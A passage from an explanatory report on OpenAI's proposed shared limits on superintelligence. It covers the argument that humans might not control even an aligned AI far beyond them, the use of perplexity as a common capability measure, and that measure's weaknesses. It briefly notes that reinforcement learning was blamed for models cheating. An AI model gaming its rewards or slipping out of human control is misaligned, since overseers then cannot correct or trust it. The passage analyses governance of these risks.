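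On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, signed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on the limits together and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step up.

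The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This worry differs from misalignment, and more testing before release would not remove it.

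If the limits cover internal models, they have a clear advantage over rules about release dates, because a company could not avoid them by keeping a model secret. Its internal models would also stop advancing at each limit, which would give the public versions time to catch up.

The labs would need a common measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it follows directly from the average loss:

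perplexity = e^(loss)

A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as it would be with three equally likely options. Lower values are better, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to measure it on the same text, which none of their models had seen in training. It also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly if one has had far more reinforcement learning, so a company that reached the limit could keep improving its model by other means. The limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which the employees in the Axios report blamed for cheating.

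Nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to a given level of ability relative to people, so labs would have to set the limit by judgement and revise it after seeing what models near it can do. They also have no settled way to show that their safeguards are good enough for the next step, which is the problem Cotra describes. An agreement could keep the limit in place until there is evidence that the safeguards are good enough, but then a company close to the limit would have the most to gain from declaring weak evidence sufficient.
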